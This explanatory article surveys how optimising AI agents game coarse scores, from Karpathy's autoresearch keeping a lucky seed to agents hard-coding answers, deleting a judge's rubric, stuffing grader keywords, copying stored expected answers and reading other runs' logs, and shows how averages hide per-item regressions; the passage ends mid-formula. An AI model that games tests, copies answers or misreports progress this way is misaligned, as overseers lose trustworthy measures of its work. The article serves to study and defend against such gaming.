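# How optimising agents game a coarse score when it is their only feedback

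## What happens when an agent is given one number to improve?

Metric gaming means improving a measured result without improving the work it stands for. Economists and social scientists have written about it for half a century, mostly with banks, schools and government offices in mind. It now also arises in software, where developers leave AI agents alone for hours with a task, a scoring script and an instruction to improve the score. An optimising agent is any person, program or AI system that repeatedly changes its work to improve a measured result. AI agents usually do this in a keep-if-better loop, in which the agent proposes a change, a script scores the result, and the agent keeps the change only if the score has improved. These loops are easy to set up and often produce good work, but they keep any change that improves the score, whether or not it improves the work.

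### Autoresearch and the lucky seed

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a loop in which an AI coding agent edits the training script for a small language model and keeps each change only if the score improves. Karpathy (2026) sums up the design as "One GPU, one file, one metric." The file is a script of about 630 lines that contains the whole model and training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The agent has instructions not to change a separate file, which holds the data preparation and scoring code. The human writes a page of plain English telling the agent how to proceed, then leaves the agent to run overnight.

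The agent then edits the script, trains a model for exactly five minutes, reads the result, and keeps or reverts the edit. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night.

The result is a single number, validation bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what came before it. The scoring code adds up −log₂ of these probabilities over text that the model did not train on, then divides the total by the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies, because the number of bytes does not depend on how a model splits the text into pieces.

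In one overnight session the agent brought this number down from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Some of what it found was useful. In *Auto-research*, the blogger adlrocha highlights its discovery that part of the model had been running without regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's internal weights small), which the people who had tuned the code for months had missed.

On the progress chart that Karpathy published with the project, the last improvement the agent kept was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. Training a language model starts from random numbers, and the seed determines which ones. Nothing about 137 makes it a better seed than 42. The run with 137 happened to score slightly lower, so the loop kept it, as it would keep any lucky result. In a later session, Karpathy wrote that "these things are fragile", noting that seed 137 did not help and that a change to the learning-rate warm-up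 had also failed to reproduce.

Other developers have since built a check for this into the loop. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems that first measures how much the score varies between seeds without any edit. The agent then counts a gain only if it also appears on fresh seeds.

### Many of the gains were real

The loop produces more than flukes like the seed. Karpathy also left an agent running for two days on a small model with 12 layers. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. According to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), a newsletter summary of Karpathy's announcement, the improvements added up when combined and carried over to a model with 24 layers.

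The test of the larger model was fairly demanding. Karpathy keeps a public record of how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a composite of 22 evaluations. With the agent's changes, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. He reports in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that he trained the new version five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, above the 0.2565 needed to match GPT-2. Repeating the training was necessary because scores vary between identical runs. For the previous record, he ran the same command seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, three of which fell short of GPT-2's.

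The agent's changes held up on a bigger model, on a measure other than bits per byte, and over several runs, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. But we can't use this result to calculate the ratio of real to spurious gains, because the 20 changes came from a private version of autoresearch and apparently not from the session that produced the seed change.

Other reports of success are harder to judge. Kahn relays a claim by Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, that an overnight run of 37 experiments on a model trained on company data improved its score by 19%. A higher score doesn't establish that Shopify's users noticed any difference.

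### Proxy scores, true quality and coarse feedback

Karpathy wanted the loop to find a better recipe for training language models. That is the true quality of the work, meaning what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone measures it. The agent was given a proxy score, the number it has to improve in place of true quality. In autoresearch the proxy is several steps removed from true quality. Bits per byte after five minutes of training on a small model stands in for bits per byte on a larger model, which stands in for CORE, which stands in for the abilities that people associate with GPT-2. Karpathy had a sensible reason to optimise the first of these measures, since bits per byte is quick to compute and, according to the nanochat notes, less noisy than CORE.

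Metric gaming is improving the proxy score through changes that leave true quality the same or lower it. The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers the agent that changed the seed whether or not that agent was trying to fool anyone.

The seed change gamed the score because Karpathy wanted a better training recipe, and changing the seed did not improve the recipe. The model trained with seed 137 did predict the validation text a little better, so the change would have been a genuine improvement if he had wanted that particular model. But nobody keeps a model trained for five minutes. Whether a change counts as gaming therefore depends on what people want from the work, which cannot be determined from the score.

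Bits per byte is also an aggregate score, one number that summarises results on many items. An item is anything one could judge separately, such as a test case, a requirement or, here, a passage of validation text. Suppose an edit lowers the average by 0.001. Every passage may have become slightly easier to predict, or the model may have got better at news articles and worse at computer code, with the gain slightly larger than the loss. The agent receives the same number in both cases, and the loop keeps the edit. This feedback is coarse, meaning that the agent learns that the average changed but not which items changed or why.

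### From Campbell and Goodhart to overnight agents

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, gave an early version of the general warning in work dating back to 1969. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make decisions in a society, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made a narrower point in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He argued that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might find a steady relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy, use it to set policy, and then discover that banks and borrowers had changed their behaviour in response.

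The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, gave Goodhart's law the wording that most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a remark by Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability a year earlier. The example was examinations, whose results become a poor guide to the differences between students once everyone expects good results.

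Taken literally, Strathern's wording is too strong for autoresearch. Bits per byte was the target for some 700 attempts, and the edits chosen with it still sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The mechanism also differs. Goodhart's banks and Strathern's universities know about the target and adjust to it. The language model that autoresearch trains for five minutes has no information about the target, so the pressure comes from the search, which tries many edits and keeps those with the best scores. Later theorists have split Goodhart's law into four effects because of differences like this.

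That search is much faster than anything Campbell or Goodhart had in mind. A school that teaches to the test gets one set of results a year, so parents and inspectors have time to notice. An autoresearch agent gets a hundred results overnight, all computed on the same validation text. The accumulated edits may therefore come to fit that text in particular, as adlrocha points out. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has already run longer searches, in which agents built on 18 different models worked for up to eight days at a time in a similar contest to speed up training.

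The range of possible edits has grown as well. Critics quoted by Kahn objected that autoresearch just rediscovers AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically finding better models. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because in autoresearch a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. The reply is fair, but the same freedom that let an agent find the missing regularisation also let it game the score by editing the seed. Karpathy expects the practice to spread to "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Many such metrics will track true quality less closely than bits per byte does.

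### Miscalibration, gaming and tampering

People often say "the metric is broken" about three different problems. A score can be miscalibrated, so it measures true quality inaccurately even when nobody is optimising it. An agent can game the score within the rules. Or an agent can tamper with the scoring by altering the scoring code, the test data or the recorded results. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran a loop modelled on Karpathy's in which all three problems are easy to tell apart.

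The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. A program was given an error-prone automatic transcript of a recording and had to work out which verses the user had recited and divide the transcript between them, or recognise that the recording was not a recitation. The score was the sum of three error rates over 258 recordings, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, made three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

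The score was miscalibrated before either agent started, because two recordings had inconsistent labels. A program that returned the official answers would have scored about 0.008 instead of 0. Two of the Codex runs scored better than that, at 0.0061 and 0.0050, because they handled those recordings differently from the labels.

The weighting of the score caused a larger distortion in a follow-up study, because the test set contained only two recordings that were not recitations. Mistaking one of them for a recitation added 0.5 to the score. One Codex program made that mistake and scored 0.588, although on the other recordings it did about as well as its two siblings, which scored 0.087 and 0.079. Faults like these call for better labels and weights, and would mislead a reader of the scores even without any optimisation.

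The gaming in the first study was more dramatic. The Codex runs averaged 0.0071 and the Claude runs 0.0783, where lower is better. Both agents had arrived at the same general method, and Codex was only modestly ahead when the Claude runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex gained most of its final lead afterwards, largely by writing answers to individual recordings into the program. The three Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while the Claude programs contained none. One entry matched a single garbled transcript and returned the matching verse number. Such an entry lowers the score but is useless for any other recording. The instructions did not prohibit this.

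Detailed feedback made the gaming easier here, so coarse feedback can't explain it. For every recording that a program got wrong, the scoring script printed the correct verse numbers, and Codex's late experiments copied them. Claude explicitly refused to write special cases for single recordings, even though the score did not reward this restraint. Askarbekuly and colleagues rightly decline to treat the contrast with Codex as a lasting difference between the two products, because they had only three runs per agent on one task. The runs do show that one agent can game a score when another, given the same score and instructions, does not.

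Tampering did not occur, because the experimenters had made the scoring script read-only. Karpathy's published code offers less protection. He instructs the agent not to modify the scoring file, but nothing in the code would stop it, and he suggests running the agent with its permission checks switched off. The five-minute limit is even less secure, since the code that enforces it is in the script that the agent edits. Access controls can close these gaps, but they can't prevent an agent from hard-coding verse numbers, which it can do without touching the scorer.

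Some behaviour falls between the categories. While preparing their second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues found that a Codex run had used a shared version-control database to read the logs of earlier runs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. The scorer was intact and the instructions did not forbid looking, but the experimenters could not tell from a score obtained that way what Codex had worked out for itself. They discarded the run and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project without other agents' work, instead of adding a rule against reading it.

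## How can the score improve when the work does not?

A lucky random seed and a list of hard-coded verse numbers each raised a score without improving the work. Many other such gains depend on how a grading script treats missing, empty or well-presented answers, and an agent can find them by chance without knowing anything about the script.

Several of the best-documented cases come from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026), a field report on several months of running keep-if-better loops. In these loops, one language model, the optimiser, rewrites the instructions that another model follows. Many of the scores came from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Wahi used ten sets of test cases. In nine, an agent reviewed legal and commercial documents, for example to find clauses that broke a company's rules. In the tenth, a judge rated the quality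 of 54 directories of code from 1 to 5.

Most of the sets had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and every model belonged to one family. The report is therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

### A default that beats a real answer

In the code-quality loop, the optimiser had to improve the judge. Wahi measured the judge by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and a set of reference ratings. Senior engineers supplied the reference ratings for 15 directories, and a model tuned to agree with the engineers supplied the rest.

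In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's grading rubric with a placeholder that read "...Core Rubrics...". Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose with no ratings. The script that collected the ratings found none and silently filled in a 3 everywhere. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the instructions without the rubric as its best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

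A judge that has stopped assessing the code can score better than one that still ranks it correctly. Suppose human experts rate four pieces of code 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's ranking is right, but each rating is one point too high, so its mean error is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.0. A script that always answers 3 has half that error, (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, although it cannot tell good code from bad. Subtracting one point from each of the judge's ratings would make them match the experts' exactly. Counting exact matches would also favour the script, which gets two right while the judge gets none.

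More generally, a judge that always rates b points too high has a mean error of b. A judge that always gives the same rating has a mean error equal to the average distance between that rating and the experts' ratings, so it has a lower error whenever that distance is less than b. Wahi's original judge had been giving scattered 4s and 5s, while the experts' ratings were nearer the middle of the scale. A measure of ranking, such as correlation with the experts' ratings, would have exposed the problem in the example, because the generous judge correlates perfectly with the experts and the constant one doesn't correlate with them at all.

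Silent defaults are also common in published benchmarks. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, read the scoring code of eight benchmarks that test models with multiple-choice questions about images. In six of them, the code still produced a verdict whenever it could not find an answer in the model's reply. In one case, the question was whether an industrial part was defective, and a model replied "The object is a nail." The script compared this sentence with "Yes" and "No" character by character, selected "Yes" as the closer match, and marked the reply correct.

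Two of the models Hasan and Lwowski tried, Pixtral and Llama, often gave rambling replies like this. On the industrial test, the closest-match rule gave them accuracies of 66% and 74%, against 44% and 52% for the same replies when the script marked those it could not read as wrong. The researchers also had people read 110 of the replies the script could not read. The model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-match rule marked 72% of them correct.

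These scores suggest what an optimising agent might find, although nobody was optimising against them. We can work out from the figures that Pixtral scored about 72% on the replies that the script could not read and 63% on those it could, while Llama scored 59% and 83%. So the default scored higher than real answers for one of the two models. Marking every unreadable reply wrong removes the incentive to give such replies, but it also makes the score less accurate, because in 17% of the unreadable cases the model had given the right answer in words instead of a letter.

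Some parsing errors are easier to spot. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* describes a script that searched a judge's verdicts for "CORRECT" and also matched every "INCORRECT".

 

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly, and that the experimenters investigated because they knew this was impossible. People don't become suspicious in the same way when an error falls from 0.96 to 0.92.

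### Doing nothing

An agent can also score well by producing nothing. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared what each translated piece of code printed with what the original printed on Oracle, and gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity of 1.0. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces, so an empty migration would score at least 11/20, or 0.55. The working agent got no non-trivial exact matches on those 20 pieces until the fifth revision of its prompt.

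Another metric was the share of translated code that PostgreSQL accepted. PostgreSQL accepts a function body without checking that the objects it refers to exist, so about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing. An agent could have raised its score by wrapping everything in function bodies. When Grynets and colleagues later scored an empty migration, it beat their agent on every headline metric they had published up to then.

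They now apply a null-agent check before they trust any metric. The null agent does nothing, and its score must be lower than that of a reference agent by some margin ε:

f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), with ε > 0

If a metric f fails this check, they do not let a loop optimise it. The check takes little compute because the null agent needs no model. But a metric can fail either because it is bad or because the reference agent does more harm than good, for example by corrupting a database. A known correct answer, where one exists, is therefore a safer reference than a working agent.

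The problem is harder to remove because doing nothing is sometimes the right thing to do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, a test of airline customer service. Some of its simulated customers ask for things the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar weakness on a leaderboard more than a year later. If a task only requires reading the database, an agent still passes whenever it leaves the database unchanged.

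This can happen even if the agent has no strategy. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an empty submission had received full marks on another benchmark, WildClawBench. Its score fell from 1 to 0 once they added a validity check.

### Correct form, false content

A scorer can pass the null-agent check and still be unable to distinguish true data from false. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the ComtradeBench benchmark. The agent has to download trade records page by page from a deliberately unreliable service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records. It also submits a short report giving the number of records and a log of its actions.

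The scorer awards up to 100 points under six headings, none of which compares the submitted records with the true ones. The largest heading, correctness, is worth 30 points, but it only compares the number of submitted records with the number in the agent's own report. Under robustness, an agent earns points for logging a retry, even if the retry retrieved nothing.

Zhang and colleagues ran prepared submissions through the scorer and calculated each one's true accuracy as an F1 score. F1 combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records the agent found. It is 1 for a perfect submission and 0 for one with no correct records.

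| Submission | Benchmark score | True F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records, consistent report | 0.987 | 1.0 |
| Invented records, consistent report | 0.987 | 0.0 |
| Empty file, well-formed report | 0.648 | 0.0 |
| Correct records, contradictory report | about 0.59 | 1.0 |

Inventing the data did not lower the score, but contradicting it in the report lowered the score by 0.398. An agent with perfect data and a muddled report would score worse than an agent with no data and a tidy report. A keep-if-better loop on this score would therefore favour improvements to the report over improvements to the records.

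These were prepared submissions, so they show what an agent could gain, not what any agent did. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that gained marks in a related way after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well. An LLM judge scored the answers against a list of criteria. Some answers simply claimed to be correct, and the judge could give them high marks for it. The experimenters regraded the answers, this time requiring the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied. This makes bare claims less effective, but the judge could still find plenty of text to quote in invented trade records.

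### Imitating the grader's vocabulary

Wahi's agents had to flag faulty clauses in contracts and explain what was wrong with them. An LLM judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer, and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. Nothing in the history of edits had pointed the optimiser towards the keywords, but it found them because adding them raised the score.

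Some of the 57-point rise may have been deserved. Wahi also describes the same kind of judge failing a sound explanation because it lacked a stock phrase. If that happened often, the initial 23.1% was too low, and some of the explanations that passed later may have deserved to pass from the start. The change is still metric gaming, because the preamble added nothing to the agent's analysis.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of what goes wrong:

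judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers anything the judge favours regardless of quality, such as length, flattery or an answer's claims about itself. Gaming raises the score by increasing this term. Noise is less dangerous over many answers because its errors tend to cancel out. Bias always favours the same features, so an optimisation loop can keep exploiting them to raise the score.

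Experiments with trained models are better evidence than a single rewritten prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer medical questions and scored against a checklist of criteria. Judges who had the checklist preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions, but equally capable judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model had become better at meeting the listed criteria and worse in ways the checklist did not cover, which can include accuracy, relevance and brevity.

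*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in medical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage by five points, but their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. This happened with both model sizes and in every repetition. Judges from two other model families, working without the checklist, also preferred the untrained model.

In both experiments the models learned to satisfy a checklist, which is a broader skill than repeating keywords. Both skills raise the score in the same way, because part of it depends on something easier to supply than good work. The judges without a checklist were also language models and may have had their own biases, but the training had not optimised answers for those judges.

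### Reading stored answers

In Wahi's early runs, the agents could open files, and their working folders contained saved results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. An agent that found a task ambiguous would list the folder's contents, open a results file, look up the current case and copy the expected answer. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "We will output this exact string."

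On a set of 47 contract cases, agents with access to the answers scored 100%. After Wahi cleared the saved results and removed the agents' file tools, the score fell to 68.1%, or 32 cases. On five other sets, every run with access scored 100%, and the runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The smallest gap was one case out of nine, and the largest was 11 out of 17.

The drop may overstate the effect of cheating, because the agent lost useful tools as well as the stored answers in the clean runs. In some tool-free tests, four cases timed out because the agent's instructions required it to open a reference file it could no longer reach. With its tools but no stored answers, the agent might have scored somewhat above 68.1%. It could not have scored 100% without cheating, because no sound analysis would produce the faulty expected answer in one of the cases.

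The agents did this without tampering with the scoring code. They only needed to read a file that someone had left accessible, so making the scorer read-only, as the experimenters did in the Quran study, would not have prevented it.

The answers can also be on the public internet. Shao and colleagues studied agents working on Frontier Science, a set of research problems based on published papers. Many agents found the original paper and transcribed its solution. In a hand-labelled subset, runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.850 on average, and the others scored 0.403. The score is misleading because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can work out the solution itself. Looking up the literature is otherwise a normal part of research, and it would serve a person who only wanted the solution.

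### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The best-known classification of these failures is in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine a regulator who wants to achieve a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and who selects whatever has a high enough M. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, all of which occur when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between G and M to collapse.

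In the **regressional** case, the metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Anything chosen for a high M is likely to have both a good G and lucky noise. Suppose the true effects of many edits and the noise are both normally distributed around zero, with variances s² and n² respectively. An edit with a measured gain of m then has an expected true gain of m × s²/(s² + n²). When the two variances are equal, half the measured gain is luck on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

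In the **extremal** case, the relationship between M and G holds in ordinary conditions, but selection pushes the system into conditions where it no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument whose readings are a good guide to wind damage until the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, after which it reads too low.

In the causal case, the regulator's action on the system breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without the students learning any more. Manheim and Garrabrant call this particular form metric manipulation.

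In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. The regulator may even have created the incentive. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Karpathy's lucky seed is a clear regressional case, since the whole of its apparent benefit was noise.

The deleted rubric fits the extremal kind fairly well. While the judge returned ratings, the mean error measured how well it judged code. Once the ratings disappeared, the same formula measured only how far the reference ratings were from 3. The name "extremal" is misleading here, though, because an error of 0.92 is not an extreme value. The loop did not have to push the metric very far to reach a region where it no longer worked.

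The preamble of keywords and the stored answers resemble the cobra story. Wahi gave the system an incentive to raise a score, and it found a cause of high scores that had nothing to do with good analysis. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect as a form of metric manipulation, so the same incident can be both causal and adversarial. The categories overlap because they defined the first three by how the relationship breaks and the adversarial one by who breaks it.

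It is often hard to tell whether an AI agent is an adversary in this sense. The agent that wrote down its plan to copy the expected string was plainly pursuing the score. The optimiser that deleted the rubric may only have been abbreviating, since "...Core Rubrics..." looks like shorthand for text that it meant to keep. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator, whatever the agent intends. That view is more practical for someone repairing a loop, because the silent default of 3 needed fixing whether the optimiser exploited it on purpose or by accident.

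The empty migration and the invented trade records don't fit the classification well. In both tests, researchers gave a scorer a worthless submission, which immediately got a high score. Nothing had been optimised, so optimisation can't have broken the link between score and quality. The scores were miscalibrated from the start, and an agent repeatedly optimising for them would have exploited the error.

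The classification still helps in choosing a check. Repeating a run with fresh seeds exposes a regressional gain, because luck does not carry over. It does not expose the other failures described here. A script that fills in a 3 for every missing rating produces the same error on every run, and an agent that can read the answers will score 100% again.

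## Why does an average hide damage to individual items?

A score can also rise when an edit damages some items but improves others enough to raise the average. These improvements are real and don't depend on a lucky seed, a silent default or a stored answer.

### New passes minus new failures

When every item either passes or fails, any edit obeys a simple identity:

change in the number of passes = new passes − new failures

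A new pass is an item that failed before the edit and passes after it. A new failure is the reverse, and researchers usually call it a negative flip.

Suppose 70 of 100 items pass before an edit and 74 pass after it, with 12 new passes and 8 new failures. The score has risen by 4 points, but 8 of the 70 items that used to pass (11%) now fail. The same rise could come from 4 new passes and no new failures, or from 30 new passes and 26 new failures. In the last case, the edit has fixed every item that used to fail and broken more than a third of those that used to pass. A keep-if-better loop keeps the edit in all three cases because it only compares 74 with 70.

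A total discards most of the information in the results. Ten items can pass or fail in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but the number of passes has only 11 possible values. A total of 7 matches 10!/(7! × 3!) = 120 of those patterns. If 7 items pass before an edit and 7 pass after it, as many as three of the original seven may have broken.

The 8 broken items in the example are local regressions, meaning items that get worse while the aggregate score holds or improves. A later edit might repair them, but the score does not prioritise them, because repairing an item that used to work adds one point, the same as repairing one that never worked.

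### How often updates break working items

Most of the evidence on negative flips comes from developers replacing a model with a newer version. Such an update is usually a much bigger change than one edit in a loop, but people often accept it for the same reason, that an average went up.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on the problem, compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other would leave the accuracy unchanged but cause new errors on about 5.2% of the images.

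Yan and colleagues defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the number of items that the old model got right. In the worked example, the rate is 8/100 = 8% by the older definition and 8/70 = 11% by the newer one. The newer definition is more useful to someone who relies on an item that already works, because it gives the chance that the update will break that item. Multiplying the newer rate by the old model's accuracy gives the older rate.

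Language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive versions of several models for the same tasks and compared their answers. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. But Llama 2 failed about 14% of the items that Llama 1 had got right. These negative flips made up 10.27% of all items, and new passes must have made up 10.44%, so the gain of 0.17 points was the difference between two changes about 60 times its size.

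Fewer items flipped from right to wrong when the new model was much better. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose by 37 points between two versions of Microsoft's Phi model, and only 2.47% of items flipped this way. Most edits in a keep-if-better loop produce small gains, so the Llama result is probably the more relevant warning, although a small edit to one prompt may affect fewer items than a new model does.

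Sheng and Lu measured flips more widely, across six benchmarks and six update pairs. They treated one pair, Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the jump in ability was so large. The other five were more ordinary updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each answered every question once, always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

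| Benchmark | Task | Flip rate across five updates, as a share of items the old model got right |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, multiple choice | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | 10.1% to 14.0% |

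Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, and all 30 contained negative flips. For example, when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 2.1 points while 365 of 1,245 right answers became wrong. The high rates on GPQA are less alarming because the older models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of their right answers were probably due to luck rather than skill that a new model could lose.

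Newer commercial models also do worse than their predecessors on some items, and *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) has the best measurements of this. Xu and Wu compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions in knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted an item as reliably worse only if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for testing many items.

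Xu and Wu compared three possible updates on three benchmarks, which gave nine comparisons. The average rose in six of them, and in those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of items became reliably worse. On the mathematics benchmark, the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 7.3 points, with 17 of 100 items reliably better and 6 reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where the models still had room to change, so the rates would be lower on a test that the models nearly always pass.

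The damage doesn't just add up over successive updates. On the knowledge benchmark, 5.0% of items became reliably worse in the update to GPT-5.5 and 4.4% in the update to Sol, but only 4.8% were reliably worse over the two updates combined, because some of the changes cancelled out.

Damage also occurs when agents revise themselves repeatedly. The system keeps a change only if it meets a condition called the acceptance gate. *SAGE* (2026) reports that agents with a naive gate had regression rates from 2.5% to 42.8%, depending on the benchmark.

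Predicting flips would show in advance which items an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried to do this using signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two models' probabilities for the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, while the difference in probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best on every type of task, and combining signals rarely improved on the best single one.

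Even the new model's confidence worked well only if one already knew which answers the old model had got right, which a user seldom does. On MMLU-Pro, it ranked a broken item as riskier than an unbroken one 82% to 85% of the time with that knowledge, but only 59% to 63% of the time without it. Guessing would give 50%. Sheng and Lu also compared the two models to choose the riskiest 10% of questions, and sent those back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, did not change in another, and fell by 0.3 points in a third. Running the items again is a more dependable way to find the broken ones.

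### Damage to a small group

Broken items matter more when they have something in common. If a group makes up a share p of all items, then

change in average = p × (change in the group) + (1 − p) × (change in the rest)

Suppose rare diseases make up 5% of the cases in a medical test. An edit lowers accuracy on them by 20 points and raises accuracy on the other cases by 2 points. The average rises by 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 2 = 0.9 points, so a loop whose only feedback is the average would keep the edit.

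Researchers in medical imaging call a related problem hidden stratification, in which the data contain unidentified subgroups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. The affected subgroups tended to be rare, poorly labelled or subtly different from other cases. These results concern a model at one point in time, so they show that a good average can hide a weak subgroup, but not that an update made the subgroup worse.

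Xu and Wu report that accuracy on the knowledge benchmark rose by 2.3 points overall between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while accuracy on its medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. Only 57 of the 500 questions were medical, so their decline lowered the overall score by less than 0.4 points. Losing two of the medical questions completely would be enough to explain the fall, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse at medicine in general. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 74.4% on the same questions.

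*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) used larger groups, giving two pairs of small models 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics and repeating each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall and gained in three of the subjects, but in physics it was reliably worse on about three questions for every two on which it was reliably better. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 overall but did worse in law.

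The evidence is stronger for Llama than for Qwen. Cacioli shuffled the version labels to find out how many reliable changes chance would produce. The number of questions that got worse was above the chance range for Llama but not for Qwen. In both pairs, though, the pattern of gains and losses differed between subjects by more than chance would explain.

The researchers in these studies had subject labels, so they knew where to look, but the important group often has no label. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose strategy improved its target metric while accuracy on hard cases fell by 1% and the diversity of solutions fell by 4%. The agent tracked only the target metric, so it had no information about either loss. Anyone who keeps the result for every item can sort the items into groups later and look for a decline, which is impossible with only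 the averages.

### Effort goes where it is cheap

Equal weights also affect what an agent tries to improve. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled the general problem of an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. In their model, effort on one task makes effort on another harder, so strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage sometimes works better than a reward for the part the employer can measure.

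Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this model to AI benchmarks. A benchmark designer chooses how much each item counts, and an AI lab then decides what to improve. The simplest version treats items separately. Suppose that raising an item's score by g costs the lab g²/(2x), where x is the item's improvability. A larger x means that improvement is cheaper. If the item has weight v in the benchmark, the lab's benefit minus its cost is

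vg − g²/(2x)

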